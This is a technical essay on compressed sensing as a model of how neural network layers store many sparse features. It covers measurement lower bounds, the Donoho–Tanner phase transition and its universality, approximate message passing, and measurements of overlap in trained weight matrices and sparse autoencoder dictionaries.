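The lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues also holds when the matrix is random and the decoder may fail on any given input with probability 1/4. The proof uses a communication game in which Alice holds a long string of bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob must work out one of the bits from the message, given all the bits that come after it. By a known theorem, the message must be about as long as the string. Alice cuts her string into log n pieces, uses each piece to pick a vector from Y, and adds these vectors with weights D, D², D³ and so on, where D = 2C + 3, to form x. She sends Bob Wx, rounded to order log n bits per entry. Bob subtracts the contribution of the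 vectors he already knows and runs the decoder on what is left. The largest remaining vector corresponds to the piece he needs, and he can identify it because the smaller ones act as its tail. The string has order k log(n/k) · log n bits and the message has order m log n, so m must again be at least a constant times k log(n/k). Simply counting supports would not give this bound, because each entry carries order log n bits, but packing log n vectors into one input cancels that factor.

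The bound applies only to linear measurements. Do Ba and colleagues point out that a non-linear method can store a sparse vector using on the order of k numbers, by listing the positions and values of its largest entries. A network could conceivably do something similar, but its activations would then no longer be a sum of fixed feature directions.

### How much noise brings the logarithm back

The effect of noise is easiest to see in bits. Price and Woodruff, in *(1 + ε)-approximate Sparse Recovery*, treat each measurement as a noisy channel. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, one measurement carries at most

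½ log2(1 + SNR)

bits about the input, where SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Parulekar and Parulekar (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing*, work through the case of a single active feature. Finding it among a million takes about 20 bits, and with an SNR of 1,000 each measurement supplies at most 5, so no decoder can reliably manage with fewer than about four.

With 100 active features, the decoder needs about 1,468 bits to identify the support. At an SNR of 1,000, that takes at least 295 neurons. When the noise is as strong as the signal, each neuron carries at most half a bit, so the minimum rises to about 2,900 of the 4,096 available neurons.

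If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) stays fixed as n grows, the number of measurements must grow as k log(n/k). But if the SNR rises to n/k, each measurement can carry about ½ log2(n/k) bits. This cancels the logarithm in the bound, which falls to about 2k measurements.

Similarly, Do Ba and colleagues show that order k measurements are enough to identify y if the tail in their packing argument is drawn at random. A random tail spreads over all n features, so its Euclidean length is tiny even when its l1 norm is comparable to that of y. In a network, a background of weak, unrelated features may therefore be much less harmful than the worst-case theorem suggests. This argument does not cover noise that stays at a fixed fraction of the signal.

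Basis pursuit, however, needs the logarithm even without noise. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010), in *The Gelfand widths of ℓp-balls for 0 < p ≤ 1*, prove that if it recovers every k-sparse vector, with k even, then

m ≥ 0.455 · (k/2) · ln(n/(2k)).

Another packing argument defines the distance between two activation vectors as the smallest l1 norm of any input that produces their difference. Because basis pursuit succeeds, this distance equals the l1 distance between the inputs whenever their difference is k-sparse. A large family of (k/2)-sparse vectors therefore stays well separated in activation space, and m dimensions can hold at most 3^m of them.

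### The constant matters

These theorems establish how the required number of dimensions grows, but they are little help in deciding whether 4,096 is enough in the running example. The lower bound of Foucart and colleagues comes to about 194 dimensions, which is below the 200 that uniqueness already requires. The packing bound of Do Ba and colleagues gives about 190 for C = 2. In the proof by Baraniuk and colleagues, setting η = 0.306 satisfies the condition θ_2k < 1/√2 for basis pursuit, and the formula then gives about 500,000 dimensions as sufficient. The proofs as written therefore place the required number between 200 and about 500,000.

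People who apply the theory to networks usually choose a small constant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers as the running example and concludes that non-linear recovery requires only about 920 dimensions, well below 4,096. This is k ln(n/k) with a constant of 1. Elsewhere the paper uses a constant of 2, which would give about 1,840, and credits that constant to Baraniuk and colleagues, whose theorem leaves it unspecified. Changing the logarithm to base 2, with a constant of 1, gives about 1,330.

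A constant of 2 has a basis in theory, but for a weaker guarantee. Ayaz and Rauhut (2018) show in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* that, when n and k are large, about 2k ln n Gaussian measurements are enough for basis pursuit to recover one fixed x with high probability. This is a typical-case guarantee, so the same matrix could still fail on some other k-sparse input.

The constant has an even larger effect if we turn the formula around and ask how many features fit. Solving m = c · k ln(n/k) for n gives

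n = k · exp(m/(ck)),

with c in the exponent. For m = 4,096 and k = 100, a constant of 1 allows about 6 × 10^19 features and a constant of 2 about 8 × 10^10. A constant of 5 allows only about 360,000, which is less than the million we started with.

### Fixed number or fixed fraction of active features

The same formula leads to the claim that a layer can store exponentially many features, because n grows exponentially with m when k is fixed. With k = 100 and c = 2, doubling the layer from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons raises the limit from 8 × 10^10 features to 6 × 10^19.

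But suppose that each feature is active with a fixed probability p, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Then k is about pn, and adding features also adds active features. Substituting k = pn gives

m = c · n · p ln(1/p), or n = m / (c · p ln(1/p)).

The number of features n now grows only in proportion to the layer's size m. The table uses c = 2 and m = 4,096.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Features per dimension | Features in the layer | Active at once |
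|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 44,000 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 72 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 540 | 2,200,000 | 220 |

Making features ten times rarer allows about seven times as many. It isn't quite ten, because rarer features take more bits to name.

Barin Pacela and colleagues argue that, from the viewpoint of compressed sensing, enlarging the set of features requires almost no extra dimensions. That holds only if the number active at once stays about the same, so the new features have to be much rarer than the old ones. In an intermediate case, the frequency of a feature is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in English. Then k grows like log n, and the required number of dimensions m grows like (log n)². The number of features could still grow faster than any power of m, though more slowly than exponentially. It is unclear which case best describes a language model.

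## Where does recovery start to fail, and does it depend on the matrix?

For a large random matrix, basis pursuit goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding over a narrow range of dimensions. In the running example, with 100 active features out of a million, this happens at about 1,300 dimensions. David Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated where this boundary lies, and it is now called the Donoho–Tanner phase transition. Its location gives the constant that general proofs of the k log(n/k) rule leave unspecified. Many matrices that are far from Gaussian have the same boundary.

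### The plane of problems

When n, m and k are all large, whether recovery succeeds depends on only two ratios. The undersampling ratio δ = m/n is the number of dimensions per feature, and the sparsity ratio ρ = k/m is the number of active features per dimension. They can be plotted on a square, with δ on the horizontal axis and ρ on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Moving left packs more features into each dimension, and moving up makes more of them active at once. Problems therefore get harder towards the upper left, as Maleki and Donoho (2009) note in *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*.

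The transition is a curve that rises from the bottom left corner of the square to the top right. Basis pursuit almost always recovers x below the curve and almost always fails above it. The running example is at δ = 0.0041 and ρ = 0.024, very close to the bottom left corner.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, show the effect in a simple experiment. For each choice of k and m, they drew Gaussian matrices, measured a k-sparse vector with each one, and counted how often basis pursuit returned it. With 100 features, the line along which half of the attempts succeeded lay almost exactly on the theoretical curve. (The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also change abruptly, but those changes concern which features training stores.)

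### Recovery as the survival of faces

The curve comes from a question about polytopes, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. The vectors in n dimensions with l1 norm at most 1 form a polytope called the cross-polytope, which is an octahedron when n = 3. Each of its 2n corners has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

A k-sparse x with l1 norm 1 lies on the face of the cross-polytope whose k corners match the support and signs of x. The matrix W maps the cross-polytope to a polytope in activation space, the smallest convex shape that contains all the directions w_i and their opposites. If W maps the face to a face of the new polytope, every other vector that produces the same h has a larger l1 norm, so basis pursuit recovers x. If W maps the face into the interior, some vector with a smaller l1 norm produces the same h, and basis pursuit fails.

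Donoho and Tanner (2009) show in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that the fraction of k-sparse inputs that basis pursuit recovers is exactly the fraction of faces that survive. Each combination of support and sign pattern counts as one input. The sizes of the non-zero entries don't matter, because changing them only moves x within its face.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, the octahedron's image in the plane is a regular hexagon, with corners at the three directions and their opposites. All six corners of the octahedron remain corners of the hexagon, so basis pursuit recovers every input with one active feature. Only six of the octahedron's twelve edges remain edges, so it recovers half of the inputs with two active features. These six edges join directions with opposite signs, such as w_1 and −w_3. The input (1, 0.4, 0) has two positive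 strengths, so basis pursuit fails on it.

When strengths are non-negative, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope. With three features, the simplex is a triangle, and W maps it to the triangle with corners w_1, w_2 and w_3. All three edges are still edges after the mapping, so basis pursuit with a non-negativity constraint recovers every pair of active features.

### Nearly every input, or every input

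The weak curve marks where a typical face stops surviving and gives a typical-case guarantee, while the strong curve marks where the first faces disappear and gives a worst-case guarantee. The cross-polytope in the running example has about 10^472 faces of the relevant kind, so a matrix could lose a huge number of them and still recover almost every randomly chosen input.

The strong curve can be far below the weak curve. A random vector in the null space of a large Gaussian matrix has entries that look like independent Gaussian numbers, and the largest 24% of them by magnitude hold half the sum of their absolute values. The null space property therefore fails once k exceeds 0.24n, however close m is to n. At δ = 0.9, this keeps the strong curve below ρ = 0.27, whereas the weak curve is at 0.68.

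From here on, "the curve" means the weak curve. If W is random and independent of the inputs, any particular input is typical, so the weak curve is the relevant guarantee. A trained W depends on the inputs, so the faces it loses could be exactly the combinations of features that occur often, or the ones that never occur.

### A formula for the threshold

We can derive the same curve more easily without counting faces in high dimensions. Basis pursuit fails if we can add a non-zero null-space vector v to x without increasing the l1 norm. The directions in which we can move from x without immediately increasing the norm form the descent cone. Recovery succeeds exactly when the null space and the descent cone meet only at the origin.

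For a Gaussian W, the null space is a randomly oriented subspace with n − m dimensions. Two random subspaces usually meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to n or less. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that cones behave in nearly the same way if we use statistical dimension as their dimension. This is the average squared length that remains after projecting a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers onto the cone, and for a subspace it equals the ordinary dimension. The null space therefore stops intersecting the descent cone, except at the origin, when m exceeds the cone's statistical dimension. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already used this geometry to show when recovery succeeds, and Amelunxen and colleagues proved that it fails when m is below the statistical dimension.

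To calculate the threshold, let φ(t) be the standard normal density and Q(t) the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The threshold for strengths of either sign is the minimum over t ≥ 0 of

k(1 + t²) + 2(n − k)[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)].

The statistical dimension also equals the average squared distance from a Gaussian vector g to the polar cone, the set of vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with everything in the descent cone. For some t ≥ 0, a vector in the polar cone has entries with magnitude t and the same signs as x on the support of x, and entries between −t and t elsewhere. On the support, the average squared difference between an entry of g and ±t is 1 + t², which gives the first term. Elsewhere, an entry of g contributes the square of the amount by which its absolute value exceeds t, which gives the second.

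If the strengths can't be negative, the polar cone puts no lower limit on the entries outside the support. Then only entries of g above t contribute, so we drop the factor of 2.

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives a convenient way to draw the curve for strengths of either sign. Each t > 0 gives one point on it:

ρ = 1 − tQ(t)/φ(t), δ = 2φ(t) / (t + 2[φ(t) − tQ(t)]).

For non-negative strengths, we replace both 2s in the second formula by 1. The table gives some values.

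| Dimensions per feature (δ) | Highest ρ, either sign | Highest ρ, non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0041 (running example) | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Knowing that feature strengths are non-negative helps a great deal when δ is large, but much less when there are hundreds of features per dimension.

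### The running example

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the minimum is at t ≈ 3.24. The first term is then about 1,147 and the second about 164, so the threshold is about 1,310 dimensions. For non-negative strengths, t ≈ 3.06 and the threshold is about 1,200. The layer has 4,096 dimensions, roughly three times as many as basis pursuit needs. With that many dimensions, basis pursuit could recover about 370 active features of either sign, or about 420 non-negative ones.

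This also tells us which constant to use in c · k ln(n/k). Here it is about 1.42. The estimate of 920 dimensions by Barin Pacela and colleagues, which uses a constant of 1, is too low for basis pursuit with random directions, and a constant of 2 is on the generous side. But 1.42 isn't universal either. As δ becomes small, the curve approaches ρ = 1/(2 ln(1/δ)), which means

m ≈ 2k ln(n/m).

The constant is now 2, but the logarithm contains n/m in place of n/k. In the running example this gives about 1,325, close to the full formula's result. With k = 100 and m = 4,096, the full formula gives a maximum of about 6 × 10^12 features.

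Amelunxen and colleagues show that the asymptotic formula overestimates the statistical dimension by at most 2√(n/k). With 100 active features, that bound is 200 here, so the true value lies between about 1,110 and 1,310. Their simplest theorem about the width of the transition is too loose to help here, because it guarantees 99% success only from about 7√n, or 7,000, dimensions above the threshold. Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, quote a sharper version in which the width is proportional to the square root of the statistical dimension, and that square root is about 36 here.

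At 4,096 dimensions we don't need a limit, because the test for a single input gives a failure probability directly. For Gaussian directions, the inner products in that test have a standard deviation of about √(k/(m − k)) ≈ 0.16, so 1 is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean. Over a million features, the chance that any of them reaches 1 is about 3 in 10,000.

### How much of this RIP can prove

Bounds based on the restricted isometry property (RIP) are far more pessimistic. With its constants as written, the proof by Baraniuk and colleagues requires about 500,000 dimensions in the running example, nearly 400 times the threshold. Maleki and Donoho make the same point about the whole plane, citing work by Tanner and others which shows that the region where RIP bounds guarantee success is much smaller than the region where recovery actually succeeds.

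Some of the gap comes from loose constants, and some from RIP's stronger guarantee. For example, basis pursuit usually recovers an input with 100 active features when W is a Gaussian matrix with 1,400 dimensions. For any direction in activation space, we can choose the 200 features whose directions overlap with it most, flipping signs where necessary. If all 200 are active with equal strength, their activations reinforce one another, and W multiplies the squared length of the input by about 3.2. For an ordinary group of 200 features, some combination of strengths makes W multiply the squared length by only about 0.39. The ratio of these factors is about eight, but the condition θ_200 < 0.707 allows at most 5.8. Rescaling W doesn't change the ratio, so W violates the condition at any scale.

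A randomly chosen set of 100 active features will almost never contain such a worst-case combination. RIP must hold for every set, including the rare ones that do, so failing RIP is weak evidence about how well a matrix handles typical inputs.

### Do other matrices have the same threshold?

All of this assumes that the matrix entries are independent Gaussian numbers, which a network's weights are unlikely to be. Donoho and Tanner noticed that the Gaussian curve seemed to fit other matrices too. They hypothesized that the transition is universal, meaning it is the same for matrices from any "well-behaved" random distribution, and set out to test this with formal statistics.

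They used eight kinds of matrix:

- independent entries of 1 or −1
- independent entries of 0 or 1
- entries of −1, 0 and 1, in three versions with between a third and nine tenths zeros
- random rows of a discrete cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform
- random rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular
- expander matrices, in which every column has the same small number of ones.

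For each kind of matrix they tried both signed and non-negative strengths. Most of the problems had 200, 400 or 1,600 features. For each setting they solved 200 random problems and counted a success when the answer was right to six digits. They then compared the success rate with the rate on 1,000 problems that used Gaussian matrices. In total they solved 2,948,000 optimisation problems, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

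The curves for 50% success were almost indistinguishable from those predicted by the theory for Gaussian matrices. For matrices of 1s and −1s with 1,600 features and non-negative strengths, 380 of 394 comparisons with the Gaussian case fell within two standard errors. About 374 would do so if the two kinds of matrix performed identically. The transition was also sharp. With 1,600 features and 640 dimensions, the Gaussian threshold for signed strengths is about 216 active features, and the measurements imply that success fell from 90% to 10% as the number of active features rose by about 26.

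The matrices of 0s and 1s have their transition in the same place as Gaussian matrices. But any two of their columns have an inner product of about 0.5 after normalisation, so mutual coherence guarantees recovery of only one active feature. These large overlaps all come from one component that the columns share. Subtracting one row from all the others removes that component and leaves one fewer measurement.

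Donoho and Tanner, however, rejected the strict form of their hypothesis, in which success rates are identical at every size. They found small, systematic differences that varied with δ and shrank roughly as 1/√n, as expected if the transitions coincide only in the limit as n grows large.

At small sizes, recovery began to fail noticeably earlier with two kinds of matrix than with Gaussian matrices: those with 90% zeros and the expanders. With 200 features, some of the differences reached 20 standard errors. Donoho and Tanner attribute this to trivial dependencies among the columns. For example, if a matrix has 20 rows and 90% of its entries are zero, about 12% of its columns contain only zeros, and the corresponding features have no effect on h. With 160 rows, such columns almost never occur. In the experiments, most of the discrepancy had disappeared at 1,600 features.

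### Proofs, and the conditions they need

Proofs for matrices with independent entries came six years later. Oymak and Tropp credit Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari with the first proof that the transition for basis pursuit is universal. Their theorem requires independent entries with mean zero, variance one, very light tails and a distribution that has a density. The last condition rules out matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1, although these had fitted the curve well in experiments.

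Oymak and Tropp removed that restriction. They assume that the entries are independent and symmetrically distributed about zero, with variance one and a uniform bound on a moment slightly higher than the fourth. The entries can have different distributions, and a constant fraction of them can be zero.

The core of the proof is an exchange argument like those used to prove the central limit theorem. Recovery succeeds if the smallest factor by which W scales the length of any vector in the descent cone is positive. Oymak and Tropp replace the entries of W with Gaussian numbers and show that this factor hardly changes. But a vector in the cone may have a few very large entries, and replacing the corresponding columns of W could change the factor a lot. So they divide the cone into pieces according to where the large entries are. For each piece, they keep the columns that correspond to the large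 entries, replace the rest, and show that the kept columns make almost no difference.

The same argument covers stability. For these matrices, the smallest stretching factor over a suitable set of vectors is universal. The largest isn't, but a decoder needs only the lower bound in RIP to tolerate noise.

The theorem locates the transition only up to an error that is small compared with n. That is informative when k is a fixed fraction of n, but in the running example the threshold is only 0.13% of n, so the error could be as large as the threshold. Oymak and Tropp can extend the result to k proportional to n^(1 − ε) for some small ε, but they leave open how much sparser the input can be. In the running example, k is n^(1/3). At 1,600 features, Donoho and Tanner's experiments tested only values of δ between 0.1 and 0.9. For a layer with 0.004 dimensions per feature, universality is therefore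 a plausible extrapolation, while the Gaussian threshold is better supported.

A matrix can have the same threshold as a Gaussian one even if its entries aren't independent. In *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation*, Abbara, Baker and colleagues (2019) consider any matrix of the form W = UΣV, where U is a rotation, Σ contains the singular values and V is a uniformly random rotation independent of both. If there is no noise and the singular values are non-zero, U and Σ don't affect recovery, because they leave the null space unchanged. That null space is determined by m rows of a random rotation and has the same distribution as the null space of a Gaussian matrix, so the threshold is exactly the same. The argument fails with noise, because undoing Σ amplifies the noise in directions with small singular values.

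Abbara and colleagues also tested matrices closer to those in a neural network. They multiplied two Gaussian matrices and applied ReLU, a sign function or tanh to every entry, which gives the outputs of a layer with random weights on random data. With 2,000 columns, the transition for basis pursuit again lay on the Donoho–Tanner curve, so applying a neuron's non-linearity doesn't by itself move the threshold. The experiment did not test trained weights, though.

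### Matrices that miss the curve

Exceptions are easy to construct. If every entry of W is 1, then h depends only on the sum of the strengths, and no decoder can tell which features are active. If just two columns are identical, no decoder can tell those two features apart. Donoho and Tanner remark that all the structured matrices in their tests had an air of "orthogonality" or "weak independence", which strongly dependent columns lack.

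Abbara and colleagues found a less obvious exception in Haar wavelet matrices, on which their algorithm didn't converge. Half of the rows in such a matrix measure only the difference between two neighbouring entries of x. If we leave out one of these rows, the remaining measurements are the same whichever of its two entries is active, so we can't identify even a single active feature there. Abbara and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which structured matrices will follow the curve.

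Special matrices can also beat the threshold for random ones. Donoho and Tanner point to cyclic polytopes, whose corners lie on the curve (t, t², t³, …). The corners are essentially the columns of the matrix with 2k rows that Cohen and colleagues describe. For non-negative strengths, such a matrix preserves every face with up to m/2 corners for any n, so in exact arithmetic even basis pursuit would need only 2k dimensions. However, the matrix is extremely sensitive to noise.

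### An algorithm that reaches the curve

Solving a linear program with a million unknowns is slow. Approximate message passing (AMP) is a much simpler procedure with the same threshold. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the features, which starts at zero, and a residual z, which starts at h. In the form given by Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, each pass has three steps:

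1. Compute y = x̂ + W^T z.
2. Shrink every entry of y towards zero by a threshold, setting entries smaller than the threshold to zero. The result is the new x̂.
3. Compute the new residual, h − Wx̂ + (a/m)z, where a is the number of non-zero entries in x̂ and z is the old residual.

In the first pass, y is W^T h, which reads every feature directly, along with its interference. If W is random, the interference looks like Gaussian noise. The threshold removes most of it, so the next pass starts with less interference. The extra term (a/m)z in step 3 keeps the remaining errors looking like fresh Gaussian noise on later passes. Without this term, the errors would become correlated with W and the analysis would no longer hold.

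Suppose the 100 active features in the running example all have strength 1. The interference in the first reading then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. A threshold of 3.24 standard deviations, or about 0.5, keeps all but a handful of the active features, but it also keeps about 1,200 inactive ones that happen to have large interference. This first estimate is poor, with about twelve false features for every true one. However, the interference in the next reading has a variance equal to the estimate's total squared error divided by m, which is 4,096 here. The total squared error is at most about 1,310 times the old variance, so the variance falls to a third or less of its previous value on each pass. After ten passes, it is below a ten-thousandth of its initial value.

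The number 1,310 is again the recovery threshold. In units of the noise variance, an active feature with a large strength has an average squared error of 1 + t², where 1 comes from the noise and t² from the shrinking. An inactive feature contributes only the part of its noise that exceeds the shrinkage threshold. Adding up these contributions over all features gives the formula for the statistical dimension, term by term. If m is larger than this total, the errors shrink from pass to pass, and if m is smaller, they can stop shrinking before AMP reaches x.

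Donoho and colleagues state a general rule that the smallest δ at which AMP succeeds equals the worst-case error per entry when the best threshold is used to remove Gaussian noise of variance one from a sparse vector. The rule also holds for non-negative strengths when step 2 also sets negative entries to zero. They extend it to other ways of removing noise, such as those suited to features that are active in groups.

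The same curve applies when the activations are noisy. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010) finds that, for Gaussian matrices, the worst-case ratio of squared error to noise variance is finite below the curve and infinite above it. Maleki and Donoho ran more than 90 million reconstructions to tune several other algorithms, all simple iterative methods, and found that each had a sharp transition in a different place.

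### What a better-informed decoder can do

Basis pursuit uses only the fact that x is sparse. A decoder that also uses how often features are active and how their strengths are distributed can do better. Abbara and colleagues consider strengths drawn from a Gaussian distribution and replace step 2 of AMP with the best possible estimate of each strength given its noisy reading. The threshold of this Bayes-optimal version is always better than the Donoho–Tanner curve. They find that this threshold, too, is the same for Gaussian matrices, the broad class of rotated matrices and, in their experiments, cosine transforms and Hadamard matrices.

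Even this decoder needs more dimensions than are necessary for h to determine x. With Gaussian directions and no noise, k + 1 dimensions (101 in the running example) are enough to determine a typical k-sparse x, because any other set of k features almost surely cannot produce h. Finding x by brute force at that limit, however, means searching through all possible supports. Between that limit and the Bayes-optimal threshold, h determines x, but AMP, which Abbara and colleagues call the best known solver for this problem, still fails to find it.

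## Do trained weight matrices meet these conditions?

Trained matrices probably violate the worst-case conditions. Training tends to give related features similar directions, and if even one pair is nearly parallel, neither the coherence guarantee nor the RIP guarantee applies. On average, though, learned directions overlap only a little more than random ones. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true feature directions of a large network.

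### What researchers can measure, and on which matrix

Like coherence, the eigenvalues of WW^T are easy to compute, and they show how evenly the feature directions fill the activation space. The singular values of any subset of W's columns show how much W stretches or shrinks vectors supported on that subset. Sampling subsets can refute RIP, since one that violates the bound is enough, but it can't confirm RIP, because there are far too many subsets to check. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, 2019) cites a result by Wang and others that even approximating the RIP constant is hard on average, not just in the worst case.

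A single pair of columns can make a weight matrix W violate the sharp RIP condition. If two unit columns have inner product c, then W multiplies the squared length of some vectors on those two features by 1 + c and of others by 1 − c. The condition allows these factors to differ by a ratio of at most 5.8, whatever the scale of W. One pair with an overlap above 0.71 therefore breaks it, however well the other columns are arranged. The coherence condition is even stricter, because a pair with an overlap of 1/3 or more reduces its guarantee to one active feature.

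Because W is unknown, researchers measure other matrices in its place. They have used word vectors, the weights of toy networks, the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and language-model output heads. An output head is the model's final matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

Overlaps between directions in an SAE dictionary can be misleadingly large or small. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two learned directions can be identical even though they are never active on the same input, or perpendicular even though they are always active together. Identical directions can arise when the autoencoder splits one of the network's features in two, with each half covering some of the inputs. In that case, a large overlap in the dictionary is not evidence about overlaps between the network's own features.

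The encoder used to learn a dictionary also affects its geometry. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares the pairwise inner products in several kinds of dictionary. Standard SAEs, which compute all features in one projection, tend to learn nearly perpendicular directions. A variant based on matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and removes each from the activations before selecting the next, learns many closely aligned directions.

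### Average overlap is close to that of random directions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured overlaps between the rows of language models' output heads, with every row scaled to length one. The average squared inner product between rows falls roughly as 1/m as the model's width m grows. This is close to the minimum that the Welch bound allows when the number of rows n is much larger than m. But the squared inner product of two random unit vectors also averages 1/m, so the result doesn't show that training reduces overlap below the chance level.

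Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, made the comparison with random matrices explicit. They asked how much interference remains if each feature has the best possible linear probe. For feature i, define the leverage

ℓ_i = w_i^T (WW^T)^(−1) w_i.

For a probe that reads feature i with weight 1, the smallest possible sum of squared weights on the other features is 1/ℓ_i − 1. The leverages ℓ_i always add up to m, so the average of 1/ℓ_i − 1 is smallest when every leverage equals m/n, which makes it (n − m)/m. The ratio of the actual average to this minimum measures how unevenly the directions share the space, and it is 1 when all the leverages are equal.

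Borobia and colleagues computed the ratio for 40 published matrices, after scaling all columns to length one. Twenty-four were SAE dictionaries and 16 were weight matrices from a language model. The layers had between 576 and 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension. Random Gaussian matrices of the same shapes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 trained matrices had higher ratios, between 1.0055 and 1.2018.

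Even the highest ratio raises the typical size of the interference by only about 10%, because that size is proportional to the square root of the ratio. In the running example, the interference with 100 active features of strength 1 would rise from about 0.16 to 0.17.

Borobia and colleagues could test whether the excess comes from the network or from training the autoencoder, because EleutherAI, a research group, had released two sets of SAEs trained by the same recipe at the same ten layers. One set was trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, and those for the trained model had a higher ratio at every layer. The excess therefore seems to reflect what the model had learned, although this evidence comes from a single model. The ratio also depends much more on the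 layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer measured, while making a dictionary for Pythia-160M sixteen times larger changed it only from 1.067 to 1.073.

Features can overlap more than the task requires. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 features on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with and without a penalty on the squared inner products between features. The features overlapped less with the penalty, and accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same once they had also fine-tuned the language model around the SAE. They compared the unpenalised SAE only with penalised ones, so their result doesn't show whether its features overlap more than random directions would.

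### What an average can hide

The average overlap can be low even when some pairs of features are impossible to tell apart. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example, in which W consists of several copies of the same set of m perpendicular directions. All the leverages are then equal and the ratio is exactly 1, but each feature has an exact duplicate, and no decoder can tell from h alone which of the two is active.

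The same effect appears in the running example if 500,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions each represent two features. For any one feature, the squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 245, compared with 244 for a million separate random directions. Duplicating every feature raises the average squared overlap by 0.4%, too little to notice in a measurement like that of Liu and colleagues. With a million features, an average squared overlap of 1/4,096 even allows every feature to have an overlap above one half with more than 900 others.

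Trained dictionaries look less similar to random ones when judged by their worst feature. Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which there is certain to be some feature that no linear score with a cut-off can detect in every combination. This number was between 13 and 45 for the trained matrices, which was 4 to 40 lower than for random matrices of the same shape. The combinations that cause the failure may never occur in practice. The calculation uses the same leverages as the ratio, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

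### Features that are active together

For recovery, the overlap between features that are active on the same input matters more. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose an approximate version of RIP that covers only combinations of features that occur in the data. For a set S of columns, they measure the average squared distance of the eigenvalues of W_S^T W_S from 1. These eigenvalues would all equal 1 if the columns were perpendicular. Their dictionaries had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at once. For each input, they used the 80 features with the largest encoder scores to approximate the combined support of two inputs that are likely to be confused.

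For random unit vectors, this average should be about 79/768 ≈ 0.10. On synthetic data with random feature directions, the learned dictionaries scored between 0.098 and 0.106. A standard SAE scored 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on the image model DINOv2. The squared overlap between features that tend to be active together is thus 60 to 80% larger than for random directions, whereas over all pairs most dictionaries differ from random by only a few per cent.

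These scores are also averages, whereas RIP depends on the worst eigenvalue. With a score of 0.183 over 80 eigenvalues, at least one eigenvalue must differ from 1 by 0.43 or more, and the worst could differ by as much as 3.8. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't imply RIP and may not hold for inputs from a different distribution.

They did find some evidence that the overlap matters. Penalizing it in an SAE that allows strengths of either sign reduced the Pythia score from 0.183 to 0.114. They then decoded the same activations with dictionaries from separate training runs, using orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one column at a time. The share of active features on which the runs agreed rose from 0.40 to 0.47, even though the dictionaries had become slightly less similar.

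Nelson and colleagues also describe a type of bad pair that is common in ordinary SAEs. Most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so a property that can be positive or negative takes up two nearly opposite directions. Such a pair has a coherence close to 1 and breaks RIP, since the two features nearly cancel when active with equal strength. But the pair does little harm if the decoder allows only non-negative strengths and the two features are never active together. The worst-case conditions fail here because they cover inputs that the dictionary was never meant to represent.

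### Word vectors beat random ones on real text

Word embeddings provide the clearest evidence that a matrix can fail these conditions and still work well. They assign similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. If the columns of W are word vectors and x counts how often each word occurs in a document, then Wx is the sum of the document's word vectors. Recovering the words from that sum is a compressed-sensing problem with a known W.

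In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (2018), Arora, Khodak and colleagues summed the word vectors in each document from two collections of film reviews, then ran basis pursuit on the sum to recover its words. They varied the number of dimensions from 50 to 1,600 and compared vectors trained on Amazon reviews with random vectors of 1s and −1s, scaled to length one. The trained vectors cannot satisfy RIP or have low coherence, because synonyms have large inner products. Even so, nearly perfect recovery took only about half as many dimensions with the trained vectors as with the random ones.

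*On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (Khodak, 2018) compared recovery on 1,000 real documents with recovery on sets of words picked at random, using 200-dimensional vectors. Trained word vectors did better than random vectors on the real documents, where the words belong together, and worse on the random sets. Vectors trained by other methods and on other collections of text gave similar results, though less efficiently. Recovery also depended on the decoder, since orthogonal matching pursuit sometimes did poorly where basis pursuit succeeded.

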